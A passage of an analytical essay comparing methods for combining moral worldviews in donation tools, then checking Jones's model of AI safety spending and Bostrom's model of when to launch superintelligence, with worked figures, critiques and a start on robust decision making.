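Suppose a donor considers two theories equally likely. Under one, a year of chicken suffering matters 1% as much as a year of human suffering, and under the other, it matters just as much. The donor can prevent either one year of human suffering or ten years of chicken suffering.

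| Unit that both theories share | Value of helping the human | Value of helping the chickens |
|---|---|---|
| A human year counts as 1 | 1 | 10 × (0.01 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.05 |
| A chicken year counts as 1 | (100 + 1) ÷ 2 = 50.5 | 10 |

The donor's beliefs are the same in both rows, but the recommendation changes. In the first row, the two theories give human suffering the same weight and differ only on chickens. Donor Compass does this too, giving a year of human disability a weight of 1 under every worldview. That is reasonable for someone who is unsure only about how much chickens feel. It is harder to justify when the theories differ more deeply, such as when one weighs up welfare and the other absolutely forbids certain acts.

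Normalising is meant to avoid the problem by giving every theory equal influence. One version rescales each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Another gives all theories' scores the same variance, which Newberry and Ord report as the most promising approach so far. The first version changes the 80/20 donor's totals substantially.

| How the scores are combined | GiveWell | Sentinel Bio |
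|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 19,800 | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1, with only these two funds available | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1, with the AI fund also available | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With two funds, each worldview's favourite scores 1 and the other fund scores 0, so the money goes to GiveWell. Adding the AI fund moves the money back to Sentinel Bio. The AI fund does so badly under the sceptical worldview that it now scores the 0 there, which raises Sentinel Bio to 0.98, almost level with GiveWell. Yet nobody would choose the AI fund, because it scores below Sentinel Bio under both worldviews. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only after excluding any option that another option beats under every theory. This excludes the AI fund, and the money goes to GiveWell again.

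Giving every theory equal say also has a drawback, because a theory under which the choice hardly matters gets as much influence as one under which it matters enormously. Expected choiceworthiness, meanwhile, faces philosophical objections beyond the problem of comparing units across theories. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that it is undefined, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. The paper also argues that every method for deciding under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results, so it doesn't favour the rival methods.

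### Bargaining between worldviews

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics for predicting the deal that negotiators will strike. They treat theories as negotiators and choose the option a that maximises:

Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option a under theory i, and dᵢ is the value under the same theory of the "disagreement point", the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. Π means multiplying together the terms for all the theories. Multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 raises the product by the same factor for every option, so the ranking stays the same and the theories don't need a common unit.

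Bargaining favours good compromises. Suppose option A is worth 1 under one theory and 0 under another, option C is worth the reverse, and option B is worth 0.7 under both. With the disagreement point at 0, bargaining selects B whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also selects B in that range, so this example alone gives no reason to prefer bargaining.

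If the 80/20 donor can divide money only between GiveWell and Sentinel Bio, with no third option to compromise on, bargaining gives the same answer as splitting by credence. This assumes that each worldview's disagreement point is its less favoured fund and that value rises in proportion to money. If s is GiveWell's share, the product that bargaining maximises is then proportional to s^0.8 × (1 − s)^0.2, which is highest at s = 0.8.

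The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if the worldviews reach no deal. If the worst outcome includes giving everything to the AI fund, the same formula sends all the money to Sentinel Bio. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen without a deal. Rethink Priorities' tool assumes that each worldview's share of the budget would be spent as that worldview recommends, and that a deal must improve on this by every worldview's standards.

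With that disagreement point, deals are rare. If two worldviews each control $100, they can replace $100 for each of their favourite projects with $200 for a third. Both gain only if each values a dollar for the third project more than half as much as a dollar for its favourite. Major worldviews seldom agree that closely. Deals are easier when the favourite projects would cancel out, as when one worldview would fund gun rights and the other gun control, and both would rather fund Oxfam. Two worldviews that disagree about the speed of AI progress could also bet on it. The one that expects fast progress would get more money now and give up more later if progress is slow. Rethink Priorities expects such bets to be among the most common bargains, but its tool can't model deals that stretch over time.

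The advice from bargaining also depends on which decisions the person considers together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a woman has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories, one under which the donation matters far more and one under which the killing does. If she considers both decisions together, the best bargain is to refuse to kill and to fund the work on extinction risk. If she considers them separately, the result is a coin toss for each. A donation tool covers only the donation, so it can't find bargains of this kind.

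Bargaining may not capture why people like to split donations. If value is proportional to the money given, it ranks an 80/20 split no higher than a lottery with an 80% chance of giving everything to GiveWell. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the lottery. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one normalised version of expected choiceworthiness. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

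### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. He called the model "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined. Newberry and Ord later added rules under which the delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

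A theory gains no extra delegates by assigning enormous stakes to a decision, which protects the parliament from fanaticism. When there are several decisions to make, delegates can still concede minor ones to win those that matter most under their theory. But majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Putting every decision of a lifetime before the parliament at once would avoid the problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

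Rethink Priorities turned the idea into software called the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets users choose delegates, charitable projects and an aggregation method. As a demonstration, it filled a parliament with worldviews based on a 2019 survey of people in effective altruism, about two-thirds of whom identified as utilitarians. It then compared nine invented projects.

| Method | What it recommended |
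|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Work on global catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Splitting by credence, or Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

The worldviews, credences and projects were the same in every row. Errors in the estimates also affect the methods differently. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of a project that raises awareness of existential threats by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both favoured it, but approval voting still did not. Under approval voting, delegates accept any allocation that is at least 80% as good as their ideal, so a large increase in value under a few worldviews adds few votes.

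### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

The literature on these methods is mostly about moral uncertainty. When the uncertainty is about facts, standard decision theory averages each option's value over the possibilities, weighted by their probability, and picks the option with the highest average. Someone who thinks rain is 40% likely uses that probability to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The two kinds of uncertainty need different treatment unless the right method for moral uncertainty is expected choiceworthiness, which averages across moral theories in the same way. Donor Compass puts both kinds into the same bundle.

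Suppose a donor is evenly split between a moral view on which only humans count and one on which animals count a lot. The donor also thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will transform the economy soon. Two funds help people, and the number of lives each would save depends on when this happens.

| Lives saved per $1 million | AI soon (40%) | AI later (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast fund | 100 | 10 | 46 |
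| Slow fund | 20 | 50 | 38 |

Under the view that animals count morally, an animal fund is best no matter when AI arrives. A tool that combines each of two moral views with each of two timelines has four worldviews, with credences of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. Splitting the budget among all four gives a different result from averaging over timelines within each moral view and then splitting the budget between the two moral views.

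| Fund | Split among four bundles | Average over timelines, then split |
|---|---|---|
| Fast fund | 20% | 50% |
| Slow fund | 30% | 0% |
| Animal fund | 50% | 50% |

The bundled tool gives the slow fund 30% of the money, even though the donor's estimates imply that the fast fund saves more lives on average. With a $10 million budget, the $5 million for human causes saves an expected 2 × 46 + 3 × 38 = 206 lives, whereas giving it all to the fast fund would save 5 × 46 = 230. Diminishing returns might justify giving something to the slow fund, but the amount should depend on how quickly returns fall rather than on the probability that AI arrives late.

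In Donor Compass, some factual beliefs are part of the worldview, such as the wash-out factors and, at launch, the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. If two worldviews share the same values but put that probability at 5% and 45%, splitting the budget lets each direct half the money, whereas a donor following standard theory would use a single probability of 25%. The older Moral Parliament Tool avoided most of this problem by attaching factual assumptions to the projects.

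The 80/20 case depends on the same distinction. The two worldviews differ only in whether they discount the best 2.5% of outcomes. If the donor discounts these outcomes because the simulations are probably too optimistic, the doubt is factual. Under standard theory, the donor would then average the scores and give everything to Sentinel Bio. If the donor accepts the simulations but objects in principle to gambling on rare successes, the doubt is about values, and there is a case for giving GiveWell its 80%. The donor's reason can't be determined from the walkthrough's credences.

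### Averaging over the methods

Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to each of several methods for combining worldviews and takes the weighted average of their allocations, rather than choosing one method. It used up to nine methods at launch and six by November 2026. It recommends giving no method more than 50% credence, and says it prioritizes bargaining methods because they resist fanaticism.

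If the 80/20 donor gave equal credence to splitting and to expected choiceworthiness, GiveWell would receive 40% and Sentinel Bio 60%. Moving 10 points of credence from splitting to expected choiceworthiness would then shift $800,000 to Sentinel Bio, while moving 10 points from the sceptical worldview to the longtermist one would shift $500,000. The donor's opinion about aggregation would therefore affect the allocation more than their opinion about risk, although far fewer donors have an opinion about aggregation.

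Averaging the methods' allocations limits the damage that any one method can do. If expected choiceworthiness has 10% credence, it controls at most 10% of the budget, however large its scores are. But averaging is itself a way of splitting the budget by credence, between methods instead of worldviews. Someone who rejects splitting between worldviews has no obvious reason to accept it between methods, and someone who follows their favourite theory might prefer to follow their favourite method. There is even less evidence for choosing between methods than between worldviews, and Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* already raises the concern that the evidence for philosophical conclusions is weak.

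The result also depends on which methods are included. Splitting by credence and Nash bargaining gave very similar results in the Moral Parliament Tool, so a builder who gave every method equal credence would count nearly the same answer twice. When a commenter raised the possibility of bias in the Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities' chief executive replied that he had chosen the aggregation methods. Users of Donor Compass's advanced mode can choose the methods themselves and run them one at a time. A donor who sees GiveWell's share change from 80% under one method to nothing under another learns that the recommendation depends on the method, which an average of 40% would hide.

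## What do economic models recommend on safety spending and launch timing?

Donation tools take the budget as given. Charles Jones's model calculates how much society should spend on AI safety in total, and Nick Bostrom's calculates when to launch superintelligence. In their main results, both count only existing people (the person-affecting view). A reader with a calculator can check both models and change the inputs.

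### Putting a price on a risk of death

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut back their activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones borrows the method economists used to study whether 4% was the right amount to give up, without claiming that it was.

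That method relies on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a value of about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

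Economists infer these values mostly from small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Scaling them up to a 1% risk is questionable, because people can't pay more than they have. The figure also leaves out whatever is especially bad about everyone dying at once.

### The spending rule

In Jones's model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors get the rest of their lives, worth βV, where β is a discount factor. The person chooses x to maximise:

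u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption. The best x is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what a dollar of consumption is worth, and the right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives the rule, in which s is the share of income spent on safety:

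s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of current consumption. With average US consumption of $56,000 a year, a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable risk and 0.01 as a low guess for effectiveness:

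0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So even very ineffective spending seems to justify about 1.8% of GDP.

### From the rule to 15.8% of GDP

Effectiveness and remaining risk both change as spending rises, so a full answer needs an assumption about how risk responds to money at every level. Jones uses:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. Jones sets α from ξ, the fraction of this removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

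| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $10 million | Practice of US agencies |
| Yearly consumption per person | $56,000 | National statistics |
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | Jones's choice, below survey medians of 5% and 10% |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | Judgment about the pace of AI |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | Assumption |
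| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | Assumption |

Jones also uses conventional values for the discount rate (1% a year) and for how much more each lost dollar matters as people get poorer. With these inputs, the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year on AI safety for ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
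| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

More effective safety spending can lower the recommended amount. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, a smaller budget is enough to remove most of it.

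Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs recommended at least 1%. But 33% recommended spending nothing. That happens when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs, which Jones approximates as:

ξ × T × W < 1

W is the amount, in years of GDP, that people would pay to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline, the removable risk is 0.5% and the discounted value of a life ten years from now is about 120 years of consumption, so W is 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. It would fall below 1 if the removable risk were 0.1%, or if money were a fifth as effective.

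### A problem with the units

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to recommend far too much spending for a 1% risk. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At the model's own value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. But someone who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000, more than twice what the reduction is worth.

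The cause seems to be mismatched units. The model treats ten years of income as one unit, but values the rest of a person's life in single years of consumption. It therefore counts ten years of results from the spending but only one year of its cost. With consistent units, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × W < 1. In the baseline, ξ × W is 0.3, so the optimal budget is zero. Even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

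The same correction applies to the 1.8% estimate. It is a share of a single year's GDP, so it becomes 0.18% a year if the spending has to continue for ten years.

Large budgets can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger. If the ten-year period and the other inputs stay the same, each of Jones's results applies to a risk ten times as high.

| Extinction risk with no spending | March 2025 version | With consistent units |
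|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

The top and bottom rows use the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration described earlier, though those estimates covered the period to 2100 instead of ten years. The recommendation ranges from spending nothing under the sceptical group's estimate to spending almost a quarter of GDP under the concerned group's. The 5% or 10% median from the survey of AI researchers would still lead to a recommendation to spend heavily. Jones chose 1% to be cautious, and with consistent units that choice changes the recommendation.

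### How well money reduces the risk

The two inputs labelled as assumptions describe what money can achieve, and no data support either of them. Nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety. Jones therefore tries values from almost 0% to almost 100%, but an average over such a wide range depends mostly on the choice of range.

The curve's shape is also an assumption, and it may matter more. With ξ at 50%, spending 0.1% of a year's US GDP (roughly $29 billion) removes only about 0.07% of the removable risk. That would be a very poor return if the money could pay for better security at AI companies or many more safety researchers, so initial spending may be far more effective than the curve implies, with returns falling quickly after that.

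A more direct calculation doesn't need the curve. Spending $29 billion costs each American about $85. At $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.00085 percentage points, or slightly less than one in 100,000. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% only needs to believe that the money would remove about a thousandth of it. The case for spending tens of billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 15.8% of GDP, even though both use the same value of life.

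### When to launch

Jones assumes in his model that AI will arrive whatever society spends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it should arrive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence people will go on ageing and eventually die.

The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. At about 0.07% a year, that gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

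(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If a successful launch adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60 = 33%. Bostrom also lets the quality of life improve. If life after launch is both 20 years longer and twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

This comparison leaves out the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety work reduces it at a continuous yearly rate λ. Three things happen if a person waits a short time dt:

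- The person lives for dt before the launch, which adds dt years.
- The person may die of ordinary causes first. This has probability m₀ × dt and forfeits an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years.
- The risk falls by λ × p × dt, which is worth λ × p × dt/m₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when:

1 + λp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

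p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

Bostrom's appendix states the result as a waiting time. For an initial risk p₀, and with λ in place of his symbol r, it is:

t* = (1/λ) × ln[p₀(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The two formulas agree, since t* is the time it takes for p₀ to fall to p*. If p₀ is already below p*, the model recommends launching at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, so λ is 0.0513. Then p* = 0.0243/0.0763 = 32%, and the risk takes 8.8 years to fall that far. The model recommends launching at that point, with almost a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. The average person's life expectancy is then about 774 years.

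P(doom) affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept. Someone whose P(doom) starts at 95% would wait 21 years and then launch at the same 32% risk. The acceptable risk depends heavily on λ, which few people have tried to estimate.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
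| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

Slow progress in safety research favours an early launch because people would die waiting for a small improvement. Fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. The advice to a pessimist who thinks AI is very dangerous and safety research is nearly hopeless is therefore to launch immediately, unless the risk is above 69%. Few such pessimists would accept that advice, and most would probably object to counting only the lives of existing people.

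The average of 40 remaining years also combines people who should want different launch dates. With 5% yearly progress and a 50% initial risk, someone with 10 years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 15 years. Bostrom notes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

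### Discounting, risk aversion and pauses

Later versions of the model add considerations one at a time, and each row of the table keeps the additions from the rows above it. The figures use safety progress of 10% a year and come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| What the model counts | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
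| Discounting of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting, which climate economists also dispute, gives less weight to the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. It raises the denominator of p* from m₀ + λ to m₀ + ρ + λ, where ρ is the discount rate, so people should wait until the risk is lower. But if life would be much better after launch, discounting can favor launching earlier, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

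Risk aversion lengthens the recommended wait because a risk-averse person values the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though their expected years of life would be the same if they declined. Bostrom takes the strength of this aversion from studies of how people value longer lives, but those studies didn't cover lives of 1,400 years.

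The next version divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. If AGI is five years away and today's risk of 50% falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 20% at launch.

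Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because his model assumes that the rate of progress drops at those points. The model is useful for showing that a pause should end when progress slows, but the durations come from his assumed schedule and not from evidence about AI.

If people can also speed up the arrival of AGI, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In the example with 50% risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at about 26% risk instead of 20%. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the pause happening, because launching without one would give up the fastest safety progress.

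The final version makes the risk uncertain and adds tests. The decision-maker starts by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test that it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. Testing brings neither the lower risk nor the earlier launch if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

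Bostrom doesn't present this as a policy recommendation. Nobody can just set the launch date, and a badly run pause might become permanent or push development into military programmes or less careful countries. He finds it less risky for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. Even then, an announced delay may barely change when dangerous AI arrives, as the estimates for Anthropic's six-week postponement suggest.

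### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

Bostrom writes in a footnote that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter on the online version noted that if only expected life-years count, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants.

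Bostrom replied that the 97% is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant as an acceptable risk. The simple model ignores considerations that the later models include. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance but very unequal outcomes.

The reply addresses the 97% figure but not the comparison. The commenter pointed out that the same argument applies to whatever risk remains at launch in the later models, such as the 32% in the example above. Adding risk aversion doesn't distinguish the two deals, because each person faces the same odds of living or dying under both. The model would have to include something besides each existing person's prospects, such as equality, a ban on killing or the survival of humanity.

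### Does the answer depend on 1,400 years?

Another commenter called the 1,400 years arbitrary and argued that using a million years would have led to advice to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that his later models don't lead to that advice even for lifespans of a billion years. His simplest timing model doesn't either, as the example with 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress shows.

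| Life expectancy after launch | Launch now beats never if risk is below | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 29.7 years | 11% |
| 140 years | 71% | 14.8 years | 23% |
| 400 years | 90% | 10.3 years | 29% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10,000 years | 99.6% | 8.3 years | 33% |
| 1 million years | 99.996% | 8.2 years | 33% |

The limit for "launch now or never" depends directly on the assumed lifespan after launch. The best wait hardly changes once that lifespan exceeds a few hundred years, because a longer life increases the loss from dying before the launch and the loss from dying in it by the same proportion. The wait does depend on the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the wait would more than triple.

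Rerunning the model each year would not postpone the launch forever, because the risk would fall in the meantime while p* stayed the same. The commenter who raised the 97% comparison had worried that a model that recommends a three-year delay today might recommend another three years when rerun next year. Bostrom's table also contains a misprint. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.4 years, as the same commenter calculated.

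### Adding people who don't exist yet

Leaving out future generations has a much larger effect. Suppose that a safe launch secures a future worth f times as much as the long lives it gives to everyone alive today. Suppose also that nothing else threatens humanity while it waits. The rule for when to launch becomes:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ + λ × f × e^(m₀t))

The new term grows with time t, because fewer of today's people are left to benefit from a launch while the future is worth as much as before. In the same example, with 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress:

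| Value of the future (f) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 0.1 | 10.4 years | 29% |
| 1 | 24.5 years | 14% |
| 10 | 90 years | 0.5% |

An f of 1 is a fairly modest assumption, equivalent to 20 future generations of today's size living 70 years each. The recommendation is nearly the same for people who care a little about future generations as for people who don't care at all, but people who give future lives the same weight as present ones should wait for decades.

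The commenter who found the misprint calculated how long people should wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and they would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

People who care about the future can still have reason to launch AGI before its risk reaches zero, because something else might destroy humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The arithmetic is similar to Bostrom's. If someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, the best risk at launch is 0.001/(0.001 + λ), where λ is the yearly rate at which progress reduces the risk. If λ is 5%, the best risk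 is about 2%, and getting there from 50% takes 64 years. Binder also warned that spreading safety techniques might sometimes encourage people who value their own survival to launch, because they should accept larger gambles.

### Who gets to accept the risk

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom's omission of future people a moral failure, especially because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that the stated restriction to existing people gives Bostrom deniability, since he can publish reckless conclusions and, if challenged, say they are only what one perspective implies. Häggström also thinks the models misrepresent existing people. He believes most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live for a thousand years. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent,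 and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched.

Commenters on the online version raised similar points, and Bostrom answered some of them. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve a place in a moral parliament and is therefore worth working out separately. On preferences, he replied that people who want more time for their children's sake may also want less delay for their parents' sake. He also said that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation that the patient may refuse.

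Studying one view at a time is legitimate, and Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle. But the surgery comparison supports Häggström on consent, because a patient can decline an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch. The balance between parents and children also covers only people alive today, so it doesn't address the concern of someone who wants humanity to continue. Häggström is guessing about what most people would accept, but a survey could test his claim. The risk aversion in Bostrom's model is a weak substitute for asking people about this particular gamble.

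### Why the two models seem to disagree

Jones's main result is that society should spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best choice at that risk is to launch immediately, even if safety work removes 90% of the risk each year. A user with a P(doom) of 5% and safety progress of 10% a year would also get mixed advice, to spend 8.3% of GDP on safety (after the correction to the units) and to launch now. Both calculations include only existing people, so a difference in concern for the future can't explain why the recommendations differ.

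In Jones's model, society chooses how much to spend on safety but the launch date is fixed, so nobody can die of old age while waiting for AI. Bostrom's model has society choose the date instead, and safety improves at a fixed rate that spending can't change. Faster progress would be very valuable under his assumptions. In the example with 50% initial risk, doubling yearly safety progress from 5% to 10% lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 19% and raises life expectancy from 774 to about 910 years. Someone who accepted those assumptions would therefore have good reason to fund safety research as well as to want an early launch.

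An earlier paper by Jones, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), connects the two. Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, which is the benefit that drives Bostrom's results. The 2025 paper leaves that benefit out of its baseline on the grounds that this is conservative. The omission is conservative for the spending decision, because a longer life after AI makes survival worth more and justifies a larger budget. But it would remove most of the reason to hurry the launch.

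## Can a tool advise people who cannot agree on the probabilities?

Jones's model gives the sceptical and the concerned forecasters very different advice on safety spending. A parliament containing both groups has no agreed number to enter, and an average of the two would be a figure neither group believes. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people deciding don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them, and may not agree on a model either. With the methods developed for such cases, analysts start from the policies and work out the conditions under which each one fails.

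### Stress-testing policies

One of these methods, robust decision making, grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was simulating wars on computers. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

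Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes later gave such models a different job. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain, the analyst doesn't use the model to describe a best-estimate future. The procedure has five steps:

1. The people involved list the policies, the uncertainties and what would count as failure.
2. Analysts run every policy through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, without saying which futures are likelier.
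3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a policy's failures from its successes.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions and run them again.
5. They choose signposts, which are developments to watch for as a sign that the plan needs to change.

In an early study of climate policy, analysts compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Using a model with 30 uncertain inputs, they built 1,611 futures that all matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions by mid-century differed by up to a factor of ten. Doing nothing and using the subsidy alone consistently did worse than the other two policies. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. Even where the tax alone did best, the combination did only slightly worse. A computer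 search for futures that would overturn these conclusions found none.

The analysts introduced probabilities only at the end, in a chart with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability that technology spreads poorly on the other. A line on the chart marks the switching points, where the better policy changes. Two people who disagree about both probabilities can check whether their estimates fall on the same side of the line. If they do, the same policy is better under both estimates, and they don't need to settle the disagreement.

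The method still depends on a model of how each policy performs in each future. The climate analysts could require their model to match fifty years of data. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a treaty succeeds in a simulated future because somebody assumed it would. Running the model a thousand times doesn't test that assumption unless the runs vary it.

### Plans that change course

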